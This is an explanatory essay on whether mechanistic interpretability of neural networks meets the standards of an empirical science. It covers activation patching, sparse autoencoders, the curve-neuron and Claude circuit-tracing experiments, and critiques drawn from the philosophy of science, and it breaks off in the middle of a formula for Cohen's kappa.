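# Is Mechanistic Interpretability an Empirical Science? Hypotheses, Interventions and the Standard of Evidence

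## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network, and the connections between them, produce its behaviour. Much of its recent work concerns language models, the networks that continue a text by predicting what comes next. In a typical experiment, a researcher guesses what some part of a network does, alters that part, and sees the output change as she predicted. The dispute is over whether she has done science in the sense that a physiologist does, and what she has shown about the network.

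People in and around the field disagree about both questions, and answering one does not settle the other. She may have followed an excellent procedure and learned only that the part matters somehow, or she may be right about the part despite using a procedure that nobody should trust. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, describes its scope and standards as still evolving. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the field "largely a qualitative science", relying more on human judgement of results than on compact laws.

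### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation built from units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and "activation" also refers to the whole list of numbers a layer produces. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

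An automatic training procedure sets a network's weights, adjusting them over a huge number of examples until the outputs are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design this procedure but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A researcher with access to the network can nevertheless read every weight and activation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. One could even write the whole network as a single enormous formula, but *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Millière and Buckner) points out that the formula alone would not explain any particular behaviour. Researchers still lack a description at the right level to do that.

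Single neurons are mostly poor units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as an edge in a picture or a plural noun in a sentence. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's activations.

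With only two neurons, the idea can be drawn on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the first neuron's activation, the vertical axis shows the second's, and each input is a point. If the direction for "plural" is (0.6, 0.8), an input that produces activations of 3 and 4 contains the feature to the degree 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Both neurons contribute, so neither is the plural neuron by itself. The arithmetic is the same in a real layer, which has thousands of axes.

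The word "feature" is ambiguous. People use it both for a property, such as being plural, and for the direction inside the network that represents that property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows terms from the philosophy of mind to separate the two, calling the property the content of the representation and the direction its vehicle. Which contents a network represents and which vehicles carry them are different research questions.

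The leading hypothesis for why neurons are polysemantic is superposition: a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. The sheet of graph paper has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three at 120 degrees to one another. If the first feature is present at strength 1 and the others are absent, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −1/2 instead of 0. Many networks use a fixed function that turns negative numbers into zero, which would remove this error. If two features are both present at strength 1, each reads as 1/2 instead of 1, and the function doesn't correct that error. Superposition therefore works well when features seldom occur together, which is true of most things a text might mention. Polysemantic neurons would then be a by-product, because each neuron contributes to several directions.

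If that is how networks store things, researchers need a tool for recovering the directions. The best-known one is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of items from a large learned list of candidate features. It is trained to keep the rewritten activations close to the originals while using only a few items for any one input. Nobody specifies the items in advance, so a person or another model labels each one afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. Millière and Buckner mention one from Claude, Anthropic's language model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages.

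To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property and then trains a simple classifier to detect it from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

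A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, said to carry out one computation. For example, a language model might read "the cat sat on the mat. The cat" and continue with "sat". The circuit researchers have proposed for this has two main components, both attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. The earlier head marks each word with the word before it, so "sat" carries the mark "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the later head picks out the position with that mark, which holds "sat", and raises the logit for "sat".

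### Ways of altering it

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what else changes. In a network the simplest kind is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Neuroscientists have long made similar inferences about what parts of the brain do by studying injuries to them. If features are spread across many neurons, though, switching off one neuron slightly damages several features without cleanly removing any, so researchers edit directions instead. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a word is inside a relative clause. They then flipped that information in the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured whether the model made more or fewer mistakes in matching verbs to their subjects.

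Steering adds a feature's direction to a network's activations to push its behaviour one way. For example, Othello-GPT is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes can read from its activations whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues took an empty square and pushed its representation in the "current player's" direction. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which had never occurred in the game.

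Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose the question is where a language model keeps track of which country a sentence is about. The researcher first gives it "The capital of France is" and stores all the activations; this is the clean run. She then gives it "The capital of Germany is", the corrupted run. As a score she takes the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin". In this invented example the clean run scores 3 and the corrupted run −1. She now repeats the corrupted run with a single activation replaced by its stored clean value, and the score rises to 2. The usual summary is the share of the gap that the patch has closed:

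Recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

A recovery of 1 means the patched run scored the same as the clean run, and 0 means it scored the same as the corrupted run. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for a close variant of the formula. The recovery of 3/4 does not by itself show what the copied activation computes, whether the network needs it in an ordinary run, or whether copying another activation would have worked as well.

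The recovery also depends on the choice of score. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide, recommends scores based on logits because most effects of patching add up in logits, while probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and flatten them elsewhere. In the invented example, if "Paris" and "Berlin" are the only candidates, scores of 3, −1 and 2 correspond to probabilities for "Paris" of about 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88, so the same patch has a recovery of about 0.9 when measured by probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar difference in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. In tests of where the model recalls facts, the last token of the sentence's subject stood out much more with probability than with logit differences.

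Patching can also run the other way, with a corrupted activation going into the clean run. According to the guide, this tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour, whereas putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The results can differ when two components duplicate each other's work and either is enough for the right answer. Restoring one then brings the answer back, but corrupting one doesn't change the answer, because the other is still intact.

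### What philosophy of science adds

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. A single A that is not X refutes "All A are X", but no number of favourable cases can prove it. Popper contrasted Einstein's relativity with Freud's psychoanalysis. Relativity implied that light bends near massive bodies, which was improbable under the older physics and which the observations of 1919 might have contradicted, whereas he could think of no human behaviour that psychoanalysis could not accommodate. He also required scientists to settle beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* stresses his view that, in practice, an apparent counter-example may be a measurement error, and scientists often keep a theory that some of the evidence contradicts.

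The French physicist Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, had found a further difficulty, which remains even when every measurement is accurate. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments and much else, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong but not what. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem judged that this refuted the theory as a whole, which included assumptions about how water attracts and repels the particles, but left open whether the idea of particles was itself wrong. The physicist is like a doctor who has to diagnose from symptoms of the whole body, and cannot inspect each part separately as a watchmaker can with a stopped watch.

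Patching has auxiliary assumptions too. If the recovery had been 0, the researcher could have given up her guess about the component. She could equally have blamed the pair of sentences, the score, or the assumption that an activation means the same thing after she moves it into a different run. Duhem thought the logic was simpler in physiology, and his example was in effect an ablation. If the front roots of the spinal nerves carry the fibres for movement, cutting one should remove movement and leave sensation. But he added that a physiologist who reads a thermometer or a galvanometer also trusts the theory behind the instrument.

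The third idea is the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. A barometer falls before a storm, but moving its needle by hand does not bring one on, so the reading is not a cause of the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out what makes an intervention suitable. The intervention must take complete control of X, must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, must not result from anything that affects Y by such a route, and must leave the other causes of Y as they were. Giving patients a useless drug breaks the second condition if the act of treatment makes them better through the placebo effect, because they then recover without the drug itself having done anything.

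Understanding the mechanism behind a phenomenon takes more than knowing one of its causes. Anyone who has removed an engine's spark plugs knows that they affect whether it runs, but may not know how it runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) also required a mechanism to produce changes regularly, but the minimal definition drops this condition to include mechanisms that work only once. Both definitions require organisation, an arrangement in which the parts together do something that none of them does alone. Williams and colleagues take this to be the sense in which mechanistic interpretability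 is "mechanistic".

### What "scientific" can mean here

When someone says that interpretability meets the standard of an empirical science, or fails to, the standard may be any of five things.

The test of an empirical science may be whether its claims can be refuted. Almost any result would fit the claim that "this component has something to do with countries." A researcher makes a claim that is much easier to refute if she writes down, before looking at the results, that patching this component will give a recovery above one half for at least 90 of 100 new pairs of countries.

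A causal test may be needed. A probe alone does not provide one, which is largely why researchers use the interventions described on the previous pages.

It may be control of artefacts, which are things that appear in the results because of the instrument or the preparation rather than the object studied. In microscopy, for example, a stain can produce the structure seen on the slide. In interpretability, the intervention can produce artefacts. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library, warns that patching, and especially ablation to zero, can put a network into states outside its normal range. A sparse autoencoder is also an instrument, and the features it lists might partly reflect its own training.

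One possible standard of evidence is a check against overfitting. An explanation with enough adjustable parts will fit the data that suggested it, whether or not it is true, so researchers have to test it on data they held back. For circuits, the usual measure of fit is faithfulness, which is how closely the proposed circuit reproduces what the full network does. High faithfulness on the examples used to find a circuit is weak evidence that the circuit will be faithful on other examples.

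Or it may be replication and accumulation, meaning that other people obtain the same result and that results build on one another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on accumulation and propose principles for turning local findings into cumulative knowledge.

A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which uses a shorter list (falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability), rates probing as reproducible but gives it only a "maybe" for falsifiability. Two people can therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether the field is scientific, because they have different criteria in mind.

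There are three views in this dispute. The first is that interpretability is already a natural science, in which researchers observe networks and experiment on them much as biologists do with cells. The 2020 essay *Zoom In* is the best-known statement of this view, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) comes close to it by comparing the field to the study of physical systems. The second view, held by critics, is that the field's tests, as researchers usually carry them out, fall short of scientific standards, so many of its claims have less support than they seem to have. The third is that the field needs a different standard, such as whether its explanations help people predict and control what a network does. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network in a similar way.

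## The view that interpretability is already a natural science

People who compare interpretability to biology base the comparison on experiments as much as on a principle, and they repeatedly cite some of the same experiments.

### An argument from instruments

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) begin with the history of scientific instruments. Microscopes let people see cells, and cell biology followed. X-ray crystallography helped reveal the structure of DNA, and molecular biology followed. They argue that the new detail changed what scientists studied as well as how accurately they studied it. Most interpretability researchers at the time wanted a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues asked what would happen if people spent thousands of hours studying single neurons and even single weights.

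Olah and colleagues make three claims that they call speculative and deliberately state strongly, in imitation of Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells, one of which was badly wrong. Claim 1 is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that researchers can study them rigorously. Claim 2 is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously. The third claim, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, could be false even if the other two are true. Olah and colleagues intend the claims both as a description of networks and as advice on how to think about them. Only the description can be refuted, since the advice can be useful even if the description is wrong.

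In the essay, Olah and colleagues also propose judging statements about a network by whether they are true. For example, "this neuron detects curves" is a claim about one particular network, and it can be false even if everyone finds it helpful. At the time, researchers disagreed about what to study, how to study it and how to judge the results, a condition that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn considered typical of fields without a shared framework. Those with a background in deep learning often wanted a benchmark, a standard test that gives each interpretability method a score. Those from human-computer interaction preferred user studies, which test explanations on the people meant to use them. Both of these standards judge a method by its usefulness.

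They also explain why few people worked that way. A large network is so complicated that almost any general statement about its behaviour has exceptions, and it is hard even to say which statements would be interesting. A circuit of a dozen features is more manageable. Someone who understands it should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, and for the smallest circuits she can work out the prediction mathematically. But statements about circuits cover very little. Olah and colleagues hope that, with enough effort, people can break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits. If they can't, the field could accumulate true and well-tested statements about small parts and still be unable to explain why a network did something that anyone cares about.

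### Seven arguments that a neuron detects curves

The essay's main example comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its early layers contains neurons that seem to respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in one orientation. These neurons are a useful test case because they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and ear or face detectors, which many people doubted. The doubters suspected that the supposed ear and face detectors respond to a texture or something else that tends to accompany ears or faces. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve neurons do detect curves.

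Three of these come from interventions on the image. In feature visualisation, a program adjusts an image to maximise one neuron's activation, and the result reliably contains curves. Olah and colleagues count this as evidence of a causal link, because the program added everything in the image for its effect on the neuron. For the synthetic examples, the researchers made images of curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons responded only near the expected orientation, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. For joint tuning, the researchers rotated images that activate one neuron. As each image turned, that neuron's activation fell and the neuron for the next orientation became active. Together, the neurons cover the full 360 degrees.

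Another three arguments rest on observation. The researchers looked up which pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, activate each neuron most. These dataset examples show curves in the expected orientation, while pictures that activate the neuron moderately tend to show imperfect curves or slightly wrong orientations. For the argument from implementation, the researchers examined the incoming weights, which form a five-by-five grid for each earlier neuron. If the earlier neuron is a cruder curve detector with a similar orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace out a curve, so the later neuron becomes active when short pieces of curve line up in the right places. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress the later neuron. The argument from use concerns the outgoing weights, which lead to detectors of circles, spirals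 and three-dimensional curvature, and a curve detector would be useful to all of these.

For the remaining argument, the researchers used their account of the circuit to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand. The resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

None of the seven alters a curve neuron inside the trained network and records what happens to the network's answers. The experimental evidence shows how the neuron responds to images. The evidence that later layers use the neuron comes from reading weights. This is much better evidence than it would be in a brain, but the researcher must still work out what many small contributions add up to. Olah and colleagues name weight editing as the test of whether someone understands a circuit, but they left that test to a later article for their more ambitious example, a four-layer circuit that recognises dogs' heads facing left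 and right.

They acknowledge that some other kind of image might also activate the neurons, provided that it is rare or has a weaker effect, and that many of the smaller weights have no known role. They claim only that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to curves at its own orientation, and that any exceptions are rare or weak. They say this meets the standards of neuroscience as they understand them.

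The evidence supports a claim of that size, mainly because the arguments have different weaknesses, and a mistaken account of the neurons would have had to fit both kinds of evidence. The program that builds the synthetic images might exploit a quirk of the network that no real photograph triggers, which isn't a problem for the dataset examples. Photographs with curves in them also contain wheels and plates, so the neurons might be responding to those objects, but the synthetic images don't contain them.

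The same methods also revealed neurons that nobody had predicted, which respond when one side of a small region contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Olah and colleagues were confused by them at first, and now think they help to find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. This discovery counts in favour of the natural-science view because it shows that researchers can use these methods to learn things they did not expect.

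### Strategies from the life sciences

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) use the curve research as their case study. They argue that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers should investigate it as they would an organism, not only as a technical product. Much other work on explaining AI supplies a separate tool for each question, such as which parts of an input most influenced one decision. Kästner and Crook think these tools are useful, but that their unconnected results never add up to an account of how the whole system works.

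On their view, life scientists get further by coordinating several activities. They break a capacity down into simpler ones (decomposition), assign each of these to a part of the system (localisation), test the assignments by manipulating the parts, and then use these findings to build the system back up (recomposition). In InceptionV1, the researchers sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families and traced the connections of the curve neurons back to the input. In their account, detectors of simple contrasts feed detectors of lines and early curves, which feed the curve neurons. This describes a circuit of around 50,000 parameters in a few sentences.

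Kästner and Crook pay particular attention to how the researchers dealt with the rival hypothesis that the neurons specialised in a limited set of curved objects rather than in curves in general. The researchers tested the neurons with artificial images and found that changing the fill or colour made no difference, which would not be expected if the rival hypothesis were true.

They also regard the hand-built circuit as a severe test, a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would very probably have done worse had it been false. How severe this test was depends on how many other algorithms would have produced the same responses. A hand-built copy alone shows that the proposed algorithm can detect curves, but a different algorithm might also be able to. The researchers had also found the pattern of this algorithm in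 the trained weights, and the two results together are much more convincing than either alone.

One practical argument for this approach comes from a mistake made by CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook note that ordinary reliability testing gave no reason to expect this. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to images and to written words, which makes it easy to explain the mistake and predict similar ones.

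### A mechanism proposed and then tested

InceptionV1 is small by today's standards, and studying a large language model neuron by neuron is not realistic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. They used an automated method to generate candidate mechanisms, which they then tested. Josh Batson, a co-author, told MIT Technology Review that this is "very much a biological type of analysis" and "not like math or physics", according to Futurism.

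The method starts with a replacement model. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains that this model replaces some of the original model's layers of neurons with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, that component had 30 million features. For any one prompt, the researchers can draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features with lines showing how much each contributed to the others and to the output. They prune the graph and group related features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model and not Claude itself, Lindsey and colleagues treat it only as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening on Claude.

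One of their cases is a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Because a language model produces one token at a time, the researchers expected Claude to improvise and choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Instead, the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit", were already active on the line break, before the second line began. These features contributed to the final word and to an earlier one, the "like" in a comparison that leads up to "rabbit".

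To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and added a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. If nothing at the line break affected the rhyme, this should have changed little. But it strongly changed the probabilities for the last word, while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. When the researchers had Claude generate the whole line again, its structure also changed to lead up to the new ending. They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the added word in 70% of cases.

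This is an excellent example for the natural-science view. The researchers checked their first hypothesis and found it was wrong, and their second then passed a test that it could have failed. The effect of position is the most persuasive evidence, because if the intervention simply made a word more likely, we would expect it to work at least as well near the end of the line, where the word appears.

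The result still has limits, and Lindsey and colleagues report most of them. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the replacement model missed them or because Claude does not always plan. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and they describe them as "undoubtedly a biased sample".

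The researchers chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, which made it harder to adjust their explanation to fit the results, but they did not preregister their hypotheses or make blind comparisons. Part of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is also automatic, because the procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer must match the direct effects in the graph. For this reason, the researchers rely most on changes in Claude's output.

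The missing three quarters matter more for some claims than for others. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, and one well-tested case is enough to show that Claude sometimes prepares a rhyme in advance. Such a case is much weaker evidence about how Claude works in general, because the mechanisms the method misses may differ in kind from those it finds.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

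Another experiment in the same paper uses the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude answers "Austin", and the graph contains features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), also from Anthropic, reports this kind of swap on many more prompts, using a different tool.

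Their tool, the Jacobian lens, assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in a layer's activations. To find the directions, the researchers work out how a small change in the activations would affect the last layer of the network, at the same token or at any later one, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for t′ at or after t

Here h(layer, t) is the list of activations at the chosen layer and token t, and h(final, t′) is the list at the last layer and token t′. The fraction is how much each number in the second list changes in response to a small change in each number in the first. Combining J with the network's fixed final step, which turns the last layer into logits, gives one direction per token. Averaging removes effects specific to a single prompt, leaving a direction that tends to make the model produce the word "spider" at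 some point, in many kinds of context.

The best-known example uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. Suppose, for simplicity, that a layer had only three numbers: the amount of "spider", the amount of "ant" and everything else. The swap would turn (5, 1, 7) into (1, 5, 7). Real directions are not at right angles, so the researchers first had to solve for the two amounts, but they still left everything outside the two directions unchanged. After the swap, Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

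This is less circular than it may look. The lens picks directions for their effect on the output, so we would expect changing them to change the output. But the "ant" direction is defined by its tendency to produce the word "ant", and the model instead produced the number of legs an ant has.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step, choosing the substitute at random from the same category. They counted a trial as a success when the model's top answer became the one that fitted the substitute. This happened in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

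They also considered whether the "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", and the "ant" direction some of the answer "6". The swap would then have changed the answer directly, without any reasoning about legs, and swapping the animals should work at the same depth in the network as swapping the numbers. Instead, the animal swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number.

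The researchers also tested whether the lens directions matter more than other directions that carry the same information. For 90 prompts, they built probes for the intermediate step without using the lens, then split each probe into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they blocked the remainder from acting through the lens directions later in the computation, its success rate fell to 6%.

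The swaps also often fail. The researchers tested whether the same swap works across several questions. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the answers about capital, language and continent. Of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries did best and number words did poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or that its representations of them may not line up with the lens directions, but their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

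They also predicted that a swap would have no effect in one case, which is perhaps more impressive. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that only a small part of what the human brain processes is available for report and flexible reasoning, while routine work goes on without it. If something similar holds for Claude, replacing "Spanish" with "French" should change its answers to questions about a Spanish passage but not its ability to continue the passage in Spanish. This happened across eight passages. When asked to name an author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. An intervention that pushed the model towards French in general should have disturbed both tasks.

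Anthropic's report also changed, partly in response to questions from the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who describe several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

### A strange science

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability is a natural science with strange objects, which are artificial and formal rather than natural and physical like a physicist's. This answers the possible objection that interpretability belongs with engineering or mathematics, whatever its practitioners say about biology, because all this work is on objects that people made and can write out in full as mathematics.

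Proponents of this view point to what researchers do. Interpretability researchers mostly want to know why a network generalises in one way and not another, or which representations it reuses. They make observations, propose conjectures and try to refute them, whereas mathematicians deduce theorems from axioms. Unlike physicists, who look for mathematics to describe what they observe, they have the mathematics from the start and need experiments to understand it. They also have to posit features to explain a network's behaviour, as physicists once posited subatomic particles, because the features cannot be seen directly in the weights.

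Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that concern the network itself and not the product built around it, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain from input to output, and are falsifiable. This is a sensible aim for the field, but it can't help show that the field is a science, because an unfalsifiable claim about a circuit wouldn't count as mechanistic interpretability in the first place. How many published claims would meet the definition is still an open question.

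They also argue that conditions for research are unusually good. Observations of a network are exact, experiments are perfectly reproducible, and researchers can intervene at any point as precisely as they like. Kästner and Crook make a similar point in response to the objection that neuroscientists still can't explain the brain after decades of effort. They say that people who study AI systems can carry out any conceivable experiment and can design networks that are easier to investigate, and they conclude that "cautious optimism" is in order. The caution is justified, because exact measurement solves only some of an experimenter's problems.

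A researcher can run a prompt twice, change two quantities in the second run, and know that nothing else was different when she made the change, which no one can do with an animal. This control goes a long way towards meeting Woodward's condition that an intervention leave the other causes as they were, but it doesn't guarantee that the quantity she changed is the one she has in mind. Gurnee and colleagues could set the "spider" direction as precisely as they liked, but they still needed a separate experiment to find out whether it contained part of the answer.

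Exactness also does not make a result general. Each of the 50 trials on Sonnet 4.5 had a definite outcome, and 35 succeeded. Even if those prompts were a random sample of all prompts of their kind, this result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 56% and 81%. A set that researchers assemble themselves is not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. Running the same 50 prompts again would give the same 35 successes and would not show how often other prompts succeed.

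The exact measurements also require access to the model's weights, and Anthropic keeps Claude's private. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the Jacobian lens, reproduces a small example on an open model instead.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that understanding remains elusive despite all this access, and that every explanation depends on prior theory. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already assumed that features lie along directions and that only a few are active at once. Researchers can therefore agree on the data and the statistics but disagree about what a result means. The physiologist in Duhem's example had the same problem with his thermometer, and a more precise reading would not have solved it.

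The curve neurons are a good test of how much exactness contributes. Three of the seven arguments (dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning) use classic methods of visual neuroscience, which neuroscientists developed for noisy recordings from living brains. Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit by hand did require complete access. But the case is strong largely because the researchers considered what else the neurons might be responding to and tested for it, which they could have failed to do even with access to every activation.

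## The view that its tests fall short of scientific standards

The critics in this section agree with Olah and colleagues on most points. They accept that networks contain mechanisms worth finding and that intervening on a network is a good way to look for them, but they object that researchers often claim more than their experiments support.

### Intuitions and hypotheses

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos made an early version of this complaint in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020). They thought two popular kinds of work relied too heavily on intuition: saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to the output, and the study of single neurons. For example, a heatmap may highlight the dog's face in a photograph that a network has labelled "dog", and a researcher may accept this as an explanation without ever having said which heatmap would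 have proved her wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* takes up their point that such pictures help people form intuitions but often only redescribe the network's behaviour.

Leavitt and Morcos asked researchers to turn their intuitions into strong hypotheses, which a clear result could refute, and test them. Suppose, for example, that a neuron is active mostly for pictures of dogs. "This neuron matters for dogs" is a weak hypothesis. A much stronger one is "Without this neuron the network will misclassify more dogs than it does without any of 100 others picked at random, and no more cats". The intuition behind the weak version is also unreliable. Hu and colleagues cite work by Morcos and others in which a neuron's selectivity was sometimes a poor guide to its importance for the task, although other researchers have found selective neurons that do affect behaviour.

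The field has improved by this measure. *Rigorous Interpretation* ranks causal and mechanistic work above heatmaps and rates the hypotheses in that work as weakly to moderately falsifiable.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of two small language models, goes further and fixes numerical pass marks before the analysis. The pass marks are meant for claims such as "this head is an induction head", the usual name for the later head in the "cat sat" circuit. A sceptic who reads such a claim can't tell whether the researcher found a mechanism or a plausible story about noise. Fixing the pass mark in advance stops the researcher from quietly weakening the claim when the result disappoints. The paper credits three of its most useful results to this rule. In one of them, a fast approximation of activation patching gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training.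 Someone still has to choose the pass mark, and meeting a low one proves little.

Statisticians also worry about false positives when researchers search many components. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 neurons for a link with dogs, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If no neuron has any such link, about 500 will pass anyway. One standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each neuron has to pass at 0.0005%. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, recommends that statisticians develop methods of this kind for circuits. It also finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general, and suggests a score like R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression accounts for.

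### An audit of causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, tried to document the problem by auditing papers. They focus on identification, which means showing that the evidence, under stated assumptions, singles out one explanation among its rivals. Validation scores such as faithfulness show only that an explanation fits the network, and a rival might fit just as well. For instance, a patch may restore the right answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. A researcher who concludes that she has found the normal route is assuming that this didn't happen, and Lin and Liu want her to state that assumption.

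They picked ten papers from 2023 and 2024, several of them very well known. The papers cover circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction, which matches a network's internals to a simpler causal model. One person coded each paper on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | 2 explicit, 8 implicit, none with a stated basis for identification |
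| Identification assumptions in the main text | none had a dedicated section, 6 discussed them in part, 4 not at all |
| Falsifiability test | none, though 3 had a partial sensitivity analysis |
| Validation score standing in for identification | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The two papers that distinguished validation from identification were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu infer that, in their sample, researchers draw the distinction only when it is the subject of the paper.

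The zero for falsifiability sounds worse than it is. One of the ten papers, by Wang and colleagues, used patching to find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The circuit handles sentences such as "Anna and Ben had lunch, and Ben gave the bill to", where the correct next word is "Anna". Those experiments could have failed, as Popper required. Lin and Liu still give the paper a "no", apparently because they are looking for tests of the assumptions rather than of the circuit.

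Two people then coded 30 papers independently and again found none with a section on identification assumptions. The number that used a validation score in place of identification ranges from 19, if all the coders' disagreements are resolved in the papers' favour, to 26 if none are. The problem was most common with sparse autoencoders (all six papers, on the lenient count) and least common with activation patching (two of seven). Lin and Liu think earlier warnings about patching had some effect, but seven papers are too few to show this.

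To measure how far the coders agreed, Lin and Liu used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

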